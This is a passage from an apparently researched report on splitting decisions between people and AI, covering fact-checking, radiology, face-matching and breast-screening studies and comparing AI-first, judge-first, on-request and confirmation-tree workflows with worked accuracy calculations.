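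In a fuller analysis of the fact-checkers, correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance, and they assumed that every participant combines evidence in the same way. They suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. That is plausible, but two experiments on different tasks can't establish it.

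### What changes when the AI gets better

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation, replacing GPT-4o, now an old model, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, and giving it web access. The new model alone correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best division would still leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people would add only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy, down from 2.3, because they would barely beat the AI on most of the statements left to them.

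If people instead kept the final say on every statement and saw Sol's score, accuracy would be about 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone. The researchers predicted all of these figures from the 2024 participants' data and didn't test the new arrangement on anyone. The prediction holds only if people respond to a score from Sol as they did to the same score from GPT-4o.

People's responses to an AI can change considerably over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied radiologists using an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking its findings. Either way, an estimate of *V(x)* from their first months would have been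 out of date by the second year.

Some of these radiologists also rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. In principle, a hospital could estimate *V(x)* for each reader and send different cases to different people. Agarwal and colleagues found that tailoring the policy to differences between their participants would hardly have raised accuracy, but the gain might be larger where people differ as much as these radiologists.

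### Dividing by stage of the work

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argued that radiologists and AI should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide the work. In the "AI-first sequential" model, the AI handles early work, such as assembling a patient's history from health records, and a radiologist then interprets the scan. In the "doctor-first sequential" model, the radiologist starts, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up. Under "case allocation", the AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

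The sequential models protect independent judgement only if the AI hasn't already answered the question the person is about to judge. A summary of a patient's history contains no diagnosis for the radiologist to anchor on, although it could leave out something important. But Rajpurkar and Topol also suggest that a trauma centre could use the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight. A radiologist who saw those readings in the morning before looking at the images would face the same risks as in any other workflow where the AI answers first.

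Drafting reports raises the same problem. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a hospital system in which an AI drafted X-ray reports and radiologists edited them, as they already did with trainees' drafts. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, equivalent to covering the work with 67 shifts instead of 79, and peer review found no loss of accuracy. However, a draft already contains findings, so the radiologist isn't judging the image independently and could be missing more errors in the drafts even though average accuracy hasn't changed. If the radiologist decides first and the AI then writes up that decision, the hospital could keep some of the time saved without this risk.

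In another arrangement, the AI decides only the order of the work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports that in one hospital deployment, an AI that moved scans with suspected brain bleeding up the queue cut the median time to detection from 512 minutes to 19. A radiologist still reads every scan. But a scan's place in the queue may reveal what the AI suspects, and a radiologist may search scans near the bottom less carefully, as readers do when a program leaves a mammogram unmarked.

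Rajpurkar seems to favour dividing the work by case. Radiology Today quotes him calling case allocation the most promising approach. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he has proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's assessment only when they are unsure.

The main support for this comes from the radiology experiment that Moehring described and Rajpurkar also worked on. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. In the 2023 version, they concluded that unless radiologists' errors in using AI can be corrected, the best design gives each case to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

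Two experiments therefore support the same conclusion, although they share two authors and both concern classification. Neither tested the sequential models, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in clinics before hospitals adopt any of the three models.

### When the AI's confidence misleads

Selective automation usually uses a confidence threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the AI's confidence reaches the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, so people do more of the work and the AI makes fewer errors. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases passed to people does not measure what happens to those cases afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues' rule is better than a threshold on the AI's confidence alone because it also takes people's accuracy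 into account.

Any such threshold depends on calibration. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 60% of them right. The rule would automate these cases, even if people would get 70% of them right. An organisation can often fix this by collecting cases with known answers, checking how often the AI was right at each confidence level, and adjusting its confidence scores to match.

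*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) did something similar for a model that classifies road crashes by severity. Recalibration cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.9 to 3.3 percentage points without changing its answers. Sending people the fifth of the 718 crash records on which the model was least confident then raised its score on the rest from 0.522 to 0.560, where 1 is perfect. The improvement was modest and left many errors among the automated cases, since calibration makes it clearer how often an AI is wrong but doesn't make a weak one reliable.

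Good calibration isn't enough either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from a person and an AI into a decision. Unless a rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse in some situations than the less accurate of the two. An AI that is right on 90% of its confident cases might be wrong on exactly the ones where an expert would strongly disagree. The probabilities alone can't rule this out, so an organisation needs data on how its own people and AI perform on the same cases.

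Cases unlike past ones are harder to guard against. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse satellite and aerial images under conditions increasingly different from their training data. On ordinary data, setting aside the 10% of images on which a model was least confident improved its accuracy on the rest. As conditions changed, this benefit shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, setting those images aside lowered accuracy. Under changed conditions, the models made high-confidence errors on an average of 9.9% of the test images, and a confidence threshold would not send these errors to a person.

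A lender could face the same problem if its AI was trained on data from years of low interest rates and rates then rose sharply. The AI might remain confident that applicants could repay when they no longer could. The lender would find out sooner if people judged a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's answer. This would use some of the labour the automation saved, but it would give the lender evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence.

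### Decisions without a checkable answer

*V(x)* exists only where someone can establish which decisions were correct. This was difficult even in fact-checking. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than the measured 86.4%, and the small improvement that people seemed to add is uncertain.

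In lending, the bank learns whether a borrower repaid, but usually not whether a rejected applicant would have, so it can estimate the accuracy of its approvals better than that of its rejections. When One New Zealand weighs network reliability against cost, there is no correct answer to check, because reasonable people may value the two differently. Moehring told Krass that it is also harder to judge whether people use generative AI well, because its output has no natural benchmark like the one for a probability score.

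For these decisions, organisations can still use MIT CISR's matrix to settle who frames the question and who is accountable for the result, but not to judge whether a person or the AI would choose better. Automating such a decision is a choice about values as well as accuracy, which is a reason to leave at least the framing to people.

### Reasons to keep a human decision anyway

Accuracy is only one consideration. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make final decisions in some settings, possibly including fact-checking. A patient may want a doctor to decide, and someone has to be accountable for the result. In the experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people who could see the AI's score made every decision than under the best division, and the estimated loss for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points. An organisation might reasonably accept that loss, but it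 should do so knowingly.

Another reason is that authority affects human effort in the model developed by Athey and colleagues. In the earlier example, where the AI succeeds with probability 0.6, human effort was 0.4 under AI authority and 0.7 under human authority. Suppose also that the human's preferred option is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the organisation's best option. The organisation can then expect 74% of the best possible result if the AI has the final say, and 81% if the human has it. If the AI's probability of success rises to 0.9, human authority loses its advantage, and the expected results are 91% under AI authority and 90% under human authority. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why human authority that made sense with a mediocre AI may not make sense with a very good one.

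The fact-checking experiment only weakly supports the concern about effort. Participants who saw the AI's score spent about 8% less time on each statement than those who judged without it, and searched for outside evidence slightly less often. The accuracy of their own evidence hardly changed, except on statements the AI rated as probably false, where it fell by about three points. But participants worked for about an hour at most and earned money for each correct answer. A radiologist or loan officer who spends years approving an AI's decisions, with no bonus for catching a mistake, could easily lose more motivation than they did.

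## Whether people should see the AI's answer before or after deciding

When an AI advises and a person makes the final decision, the organisation has to choose when the person sees the advice. Researchers have tried showing it before the person decides, afterwards, on request, and only when the person and the AI disagree. None of these timings has clearly produced more accurate decisions overall than the others, but they lead to different mistakes.

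### Four timings, step by step

Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether a scan shows cancer. In an AI-first workflow, she sees the AI's answer and then gives a single answer of her own. The hospital records both, but nobody knows what she would have concluded alone. This workflow should be one of the quicker ones, because she reads the scan only once.

In a judge-first workflow, a doctor records a provisional answer from the scan alone, sees the AI's answer, and then records a final answer. The hospital can use these three answers to count how often she abandoned a correct view and how often she corrected a wrong one. However, she has to look at the AI's output in every case, including the many in which it agrees with her.

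When the AI gives advice only on request, a radiologist starts with the scan alone and decides whether to see the AI's answer. She spends time on advice only when she wants it, and judges independently whenever she doesn't ask. The log records which cases she asked about, but not what she thought before asking, unless the software also requires her to enter that.

Under the fourth timing, she records an answer in every case and the software compares it with the AI's. The case closes if the answers match; otherwise, she sees the AI's answer and decides again. (In a hybrid confirmation tree, a second person would settle the disagreement.) The hospital gets the same record as in a judge-first workflow, but she reconsiders only the disputed cases.

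Recording people's answers before they see the AI's makes it much easier to find out how they use the AI. When participants in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) answered first, the researchers could count how often they switched after initially disagreeing with the AI. When participants didn't answer first, the researchers had to infer this by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't. A hospital that gives everyone the AI's answer first has no control group, so it can't easily tell whether its radiologists agree with the AI or merely follow it.

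### An early test with veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the first two timings on experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings each image showed. Eleven worked AI-first and eight judge-first. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding, marked with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. The researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image had reported it.

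Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the judge-first group. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, so there was little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers reported it 71% of the time and judge-first readers 65% of the time.

The 60% threshold provides better evidence that the AI's answer influenced the readers. A finding the AI scores at 59% is about as likely to be real as one it scores at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. At the threshold, the estimated chance that a reader would report the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 points in the judge-first group. Judge-first readers gave their first answers before seeing the triangles and rarely changed them, so most of their 11-point jump probably had some other cause. The 13-point difference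 between the groups is therefore a more reasonable estimate of the AI's influence than 24 points.

This pull toward the AI's answer made readers who saw it first more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The results below cover the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the correct answers are most reliable.

| Readers' accuracy | AI-first | Judge-first |
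|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, readers who saw the AI's answer first were right 91% of the time and those who judged first were right 90% of the time, while the AI alone was right 94% of the time.

The judge-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They often spent very little time on the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much as returning to a task after an interruption does. Judge-first readers found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for AI-first readers, though this difference was not statistically significant.

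Judge-first readers were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged (6% of cases, compared with 11% for AI-first readers). For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 9% and 22%. AI-first readers seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt, whereas judge-first readers had already made up their minds. But when reader and AI agreed that a finding was present, AI-first readers wanted a second opinion less often (1% compared with 3%). An AI-first workflow may therefore remove a human check when the reader has followed a false alarm.

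The extra step did not seem to add time. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. However, individual readers' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a minute.

The experiment was small, and different people worked in each order, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. The researchers also used a looser significance threshold than usual (10%). They cite earlier studies with lay participants that found small benefits from judging first, or none. Seeing the AI's answer first made little difference for critical findings. When the AI flagged one, AI-first readers reported it 67% of the time and judge-first readers 65%. For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The readers may have looked harder where a mistake could be dangerous.

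### Two similar error rates that measure different things

A newer experiment seems to suggest that order hardly matters. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues published it in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography exams in three rounds, at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first round, with AI in the second, and with AI plus heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps showed which areas of the image had influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale similar to BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks.

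In the second round, readers who saw the altered advice before deciding went along with it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). Readers who saw it afterwards changed from a right answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). These rates count different events, because the first includes any readers who would have chosen the same wrong category alone, while the second excludes those who were wrong from the start.

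If readers working alone would have chosen the same wrong category as the altered advice in 18 of every 180 cases, the advice would have caused only 47 of the 65 errors in the AI-first readings. In the judge-first readings, it would have caused all 61, and the AI would have agreed with another 18 readers who started out wrong. That would make 79 wrong answers, so judging first would have been worse. But the published rates are also consistent with readers alone almost never making these particular mistakes, in which case the two orders would come out about level.

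The two rates are also imprecise. With 180 readings in each order, the true difference between them could plausibly lie anywhere from about 12 points in favour of judging first to 8 points against it. The uncertainty is even greater because only six people produced the readings. The rates also cover only cases where the advice was wrong. A comparison of orders needs to include correct advice too, because an order that stops people from following wrong advice may also stop them from following correct advice.

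The experiment does show that people can abandon a correct answer even after recording it. These readers did so in about a third of the judge-first cases, whereas the veterinary radiologists hardly ever revised their answers. One possible reason is that moving one category along a scale feels like a smaller concession than changing a "no" to a "yes". The researchers also deliberately made the altered advice plausible. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the rates don't indicate how often readers would give up correct answers in practice.

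Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. However, readers used them in the last round, after seeing every examination twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Pesapane's team still thinks a safer workflow would probably include an unaided first read, with the reader's impression recorded.

### How firmly people hold on to a first answer

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans using two workflows. The radiologists first read 75 cases, judging each one before seeing the AI's answer. At least a month later, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been, then read 100 cases with the AI's answer shown from the start. Fifty cases appeared in both rounds.

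In the first round, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on 30% of cases and switched to its answer in a fifth of those. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were more accurate when they switched. Seeing the AI's answer raised their overall accuracy from 63.2% to 66.2%, but the AI alone reached 69.3%.

The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw its answer before judging. But on the 50 shared cases, they were right 64.7% of the time when they saw the AI's answer first and 65.7% when they judged first, a difference that was not significant. Because the AI-first round always came second and included feedback on their performance, the study can't isolate the effect of showing the AI's answer first. Still, neither showing the answer earlier nor telling radiologists that the AI was more accurate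 clearly improved their performance.

Judging first took longer in this study. On the shared cases, the radiologists took a median of 123 seconds to reach their own answer and 145 seconds in total, including reviewing the AI's answer. When they saw the AI's answer first, the median was 116 seconds, though they had already seen these scans by then.

People seem more likely to keep their first answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had answered first and then learned that an AI disagreed. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. If someone with a confidence of 3 had an even chance of switching, someone with a confidence of 5 would switch about 25% of the time. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI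 were right, so confident people were more likely to keep their answers even when they were wrong. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the sample is small.

The same pattern appears with generated text. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion at all after seeing the summary. People resist corrections that come second, whether they are good or bad.

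### Advice on request or only on disagreement

Showing the AI's answer after the person has decided may waste time when the person is sure or the AI agrees. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of showing the answer less often. Online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, as an officer does when checking a passport. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

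In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the pairs and could request it on the other half, which they did only 26.5% of the time. When they asked for the answer, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they did better on the pairs the AI got wrong and worse on the pairs it got right. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

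Showing the AI's answer only on request works if people know when they need help. Someone who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. It also protects people from wrong advice mostly when they feel sure, because they will still ask for advice when they feel unsure.

In another experiment, 86 people worked under three conditions: without AI, with the AI's answer shown from the start, and with its answer shown only if it contradicted their own. In the third condition, they switched to the AI's answer in 43.6% of disagreements. They switched in 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong.

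The weakness of this arrangement is that it gives no warning when the person and the AI make the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. The reported rates give the following errors per 1,000 pairs.

| Errors per 1,000 face pairs | AI's answer shown from the start | Shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Person sees a wrong AI answer and accepts it | 21 | 9 |
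| Person and AI make the same mistake, with no warning | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

When people saw the AI's advice only if they disagreed with it, they accepted 9 of the wrong answers they saw, instead of 21. But they sometimes made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no advice. Including these cases, they agreed with the AI's errors 28 times instead of 21. Showing advice only on disagreement was worse when the AI was wrong and better when it was right, the reverse of what is usually expected when people judge first. Kokje and colleagues found that both of these differences were significant, but the overall difference was not.

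It isn't clear why people did better with wrong advice when they saw it immediately. Perhaps an answer that looked odd made them examine the faces more closely. There were only three wrong AI answers per person in each condition, so the result needs repeating. An ordinary workflow in which people judge first would have a similar weakness, because someone who makes the same mistake as the AI has no reason to reconsider.

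Participants were also laypeople, and the task had only two possible answers. A border officer who checks faces all day might use the same advice differently.

### When each order wins

Recording a view before seeing the AI's answer helps people keep a correct judgement when the AI is wrong, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong judgement when the AI is right. How much harm this does depends first on whether the person or the AI is usually right when they disagree.

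In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Let *h* be the share of cases in which the person's first answer is right, *a* the share in which the AI is right, and *d* the share in which they disagree. If the AI is right in a share *q* of the disagreements, its lead over the person must come entirely from those cases:

*a* − *h* = *d·q* − *d*·(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*) / (2*d*).

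If the person is more accurate overall, *q* is below one half and stubbornness usually helps, but it usually hurts if the AI is more accurate. The AI was more accurate in all three studies where *q* can be calculated, although these values are estimates from rounded figures.

| | Veterinary X-rays | Prostate MRI | Face matching, advice on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right (*h*) | about 90% | 63% | 88% |
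| AI right (*a*) | 94% | 69% | 92.5% |
| Initial disagreement (*d*) | about 12% | 30% | 15% |
| AI right when they disagreed (*q*) | about 67% | about 60% | 64% |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | about 5% | 20% | 44% |

People in all three studies switched to the AI's answer less often than the AI was right. Switching every time would have raised their accuracy to the AI's level, but they could do even better by switching selectively. In the face-matching study, participants would have been right on about 88.3% of pairs if they had always kept their first answer and on 92.5% if they had always adopted the AI's. By switching when it seemed justified, they reached 93.2%, slightly above the AI alone. Judging first can therefore work even when the AI is more accurate than they are, provided people can recognise when to switch.

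The cost of each kind of mistake matters as well. Suppose that moving from AI-first to judge-first reduces the share of wrong AI answers people accept by *Δo*, but increases the share of correct AI answers they reject by *Δu*. Let *Cₒ* and *Cᵤ* be the costs of those two mistakes, and *T* the cost of the extra time per case. Judge-first is better when

(1 − *a*)·*Δo·Cₒ* > *a·Δu·Cᵤ* + *T*.

In the veterinary study, on the findings with the most reliable answers, judging first reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong answers by about 4 percentage points (*Δo*) and increased rejection of its correct answers by about 2 (*Δu*). If the AI is right 94% of the time, it makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 findings. Judging first would prevent people from accepting about 2.4 of those mistakes, but it would also lead them to reject about 19 more of the 940 correct answers. Even ignoring the extra time it takes, judging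 first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. If the two were equally harmful, the AI would have to be wrong in more than a third of cases for judging first to be worthwhile.

These values of *Δo* and *Δu* are very uncertain, and another task could give quite different ones. But the calculation shows why the case for judging first is weaker when the AI is good. A good AI is right much more often than it is wrong, so a slight increase in how often people reject its correct answers can outweigh a larger improvement in how often they catch its mistakes.

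High stakes favour having people decide before they see the AI's answer only if the mistakes this prevents do more harm in total than the mistakes it adds. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying the advice in high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, where they would prefer scepticism to automation bias. They also point out that underreliance is the bigger concern when an algorithm is far more accurate than people, as is typical in face matching. Both points apply to passport control, which is high-risk and relies on face matching. In cancer screening, a radiologist can miss a tumour either by accepting a wrong "no cancer" from the AI or by rejecting a correct "cancer".

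The time it takes to review the AI's answer can determine which approach is best. If review adds 21 seconds per scan, as in the prostate study, 100 scans take 35 minutes longer. A department might catch more errors by using that time for second opinions on its hardest cases. Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the person's avoids most second looks, and makes sense where people and the AI rarely make the same mistakes. Letting people request the AI's answer also saves time, but suits people who can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

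Having people decide before they see the AI's answer makes most sense when they are about as accurate as the AI or better, when the AI's mistakes are serious, and when there is time for two steps. Showing the AI's answer first suits work in which the AI is clearly better, its mistakes are easy to reverse, and time is short. In that situation, the organisation should also ask whether a person needs to decide each case at all.

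Few organisations know *h*, *d* or *q* before they start. They could run a judge-first trial on cases whose correct answers they will eventually learn, then use the records to choose an order, which need not be the same for every case. Fogliato and colleagues suggest varying the workflow with the AI's confidence, and asking readers who see the AI's answer first to write down their reasons when they reject a confident answer on a critical finding. Asking for reasons might preserve some of the benefits of early advice, but it would make disagreeing harder than agreeing, which could make readers more likely to accept a wrong answer.

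### How the order looks to the people affected

People affected by a decision, such as job applicants or investors, may care whether the AI or the human goes first for reasons other than accuracy. *Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) reports three online experiments in which people imagined being affected by two-stage decisions about investments, consumer recommendations and promotions at work. They rated the process and outcome as fairer, and were more satisfied, when the AI came before the human. This preference was stronger when the decision went against them and when they thought the AI was less capable.

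One plausible explanation is that people want a human to have the last word, especially over bad news from an AI they don't trust. If so, the result doesn't count against judge-first workflows, in which a person gives both the first and final answers. The experiments compared only human-first and AI-first orders.

People's sense of fairness also depends on what they can see of how a decision was made. An employee who is refused a promotion may feel better treated because a manager reviewed the AI's assessment, even if the manager merely agreed with it. A company that uses a judge-first workflow could truthfully tell the employee that the manager formed a view before seeing the AI's assessment and made the final decision afterwards. Whether employees would find that fairer than an ordinary review of the AI's answer is an open question.

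## Combining human and AI judgements made separately

People who receive AI advice, whether before or after making their own decision, have to judge whether the AI is right, and they are poor at this. A hybrid confirmation tree removes the need for that judgement. For example, a dermatologist and an AI might separately decide whether a mole needs a biopsy. If they agreed, their answer would stand. If they disagreed, a senior dermatologist would examine the mole and make the final decision.

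### How accurate the tree should be

In *Beyond AI advice*, an April 2026 preprint (a paper its authors release before peer review), a team led by Julian Berger of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compares the tree with AI-as-advisor. As before, *h* and *a* are the shares of cases that the person and the AI get right on their own. If everyone's errors are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is

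*h·a* + *h*·(1 − *a*)·*h* + (1 − *h*)·*a·h*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them. The third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it.

Under AI-as-advisor, the same person settles the disagreement after seeing the AI's answer. If people adopt a share *H* of the correct advice that contradicts them and a share *F* of the wrong advice that contradicts them, their accuracy is

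*h·a* + *h*·(1 − *a*)·(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)·*a·H*.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly in 80% of cases and an AI does so in 85%. They judge each case separately, and a second person, as accurate as the first, decides when they disagree. If all their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right in 91.2% of cases, and the second person is needed in 29%.

Real tiebreakers do less well. In the data that Berger's team analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Tiebreakers, who saw no advice, agreed with the AI in 71% of the disputed cases where it was right, but disagreed with it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Applying these rates to the example gives the following results.

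| Per 100 cases | Number of cases | Right under AI-as-advisor | Right under the tree, unrelated errors | Right under the tree, measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 5.8 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 85.7 |

The tree still beats AI-as-advisor, but by only 2.3 points, and it is barely better than the AI alone.

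The tree departs from the AI's answer only when two people separately reach the opposite one. With unrelated errors, it therefore beats the AI alone as long as

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 94%. At the measured rates, out of every 100 cases, the two people overrule the AI correctly in 5.6 and wrongly in 4.9, a net gain of less than one correct decision. The team's pooled figures imply that pairs of people overruled a correct AI about as often as a wrong one (roughly 6% of cases each). The tree was therefore probably about as accurate as the AI alone on average, though it did better on some tasks and worse on others.

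### Why related errors shrink the gain

The tree can't correct a mistake that the first person and the AI both make, because they agree and nobody calls a second person. This happens in three of the 100 cases in the example. If unclear images misled both of them more often, and they were both wrong in eight cases, they would disagree in only 19. A tiebreaker who was right in 80% of those would bring the total to 88.2 correct answers, down from 91.2. The organisation would also pay for fewer second opinions, so the arrangement could appear to be working better.

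The tiebreaker may also share a mistake with the AI or with the first person. A mole that looks harmless to the AI may look harmless to most dermatologists, even if the first one recognised the cancer. This probably explains why tiebreakers were right in fewer than half of the disputed cases where the AI was wrong. A tiebreaker who always made the AI's mistakes would reduce the tree to the AI's 85%, and one who always made the first person's mistakes would reduce it to 80%.

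In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) varied how closely people agreed with each other and with the AI. When both kinds of agreement were high, the tree could not beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. When people mostly shared each other's mistakes but not the AI's, the tree could beat the majority vote even if the AI was slightly less accurate than the people. Earlier research they cite suggests this second pattern is common, since people's decisions tend to resemble other people's more than an AI's.

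The majority vote is a fair comparison because it also relies on separate judgements. If three people are each right 80% of the time and the third votes only when the first two disagree, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases and the group makes an average of 2.32 judgements per case. With unrelated errors, the tree is right in 91.2% of cases and uses an average of 1.29 human judgements. In six existing datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote and used 28–44% fewer human judgements. The tree could save labour for an organisation that already pays two or three people to judge each case, but one that pays a single advised person would have to pay for more human judgements.

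### What the reanalysis found

Berger's team compared the tree with AI-as-advisor using 10 existing datasets of 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Dermatologists assessed skin lesions, endoscopists classified growths in colonoscopy videos, and laypeople tried to spot deepfakes, false headlines and fake hotel reviews or to predict who would be rearrested. For each case, the team combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided, and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

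The tree did better in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but the interval included zero in four of the datasets, one of which had only 24 cases.

The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree was more accurate overall. If both gaps stayed the same, advised people would be more accurate overall once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. An organisation that cares mainly about catching the AI's mistakes might still prefer an advised person, although that person would also reject much more of the AI's correct advice.

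Four of the datasets also included people who were given explanations, such as highlighted words, or a statement of how accurate the AI was. *Beyond AI advice* counts the tree as better in 11 of these 16 comparisons, similar in two and worse in three. That count overstates the tree's advantage, because the interval excluded zero in only four of the 11 wins, and in three of those four, people had seen an explanation but not the AI's answer. The clearest win over a full explanation was in the comparison with dermatologists, where the tree was about three points more accurate.

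All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right about 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. The tiebreaker was therefore little better than a coin toss, and two people with such low accuracy were not a good check on the AI. On this task, the tree beat unexplained advice by 6.7 points but fell 6.0 points behind advice that came with information about the AI's accuracy.

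### Poor discrimination or too much reluctance

Berger's team give two reasons why advised people did worse. They could not reliably tell correct advice from wrong advice, and they were too reluctant to accept either. A measure from signal detection theory, which studies how people separate a signal from noise, captures the first problem:

*d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*,

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of zero. With *H* at 0.34 and *F* at 0.20, *d′* is only about 0.43.

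Reluctance matters at least as much in the example. If people kept the same *d′* but accepted 85% of the correct opposing advice and 72% of the wrong opposing advice, AI-as-advisor would match the tree's accuracy of 85.7%. An organisation could achieve this without a second person by persuading people to defer to the AI much more often. But they would then abandon most of the correct initial judgements on which they disagreed with the AI, whereas the tree doesn't require anyone to defer.

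Nobody in the 10 datasets worked in a tree. A real tiebreaker would know that a case was disputed, which might make them more careful or encourage them to guess what the AI had said. The tree also used about a third more human judgements than AI-as-advisor, and the researchers did not test what people advised by AI could have achieved with the same number of extra judgements. The AI systems included ChatGPT 3.5 and several much simpler models, all far behind those in use in late 2026.

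The analysis covers only yes-or-no decisions. With three or more possible answers, the tiebreaker might disagree with both the first person and the AI. For a written report or a business plan, the organisation would first have to decide what counts as agreement.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes combined separate judgements long before AI. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also takes a great deal of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

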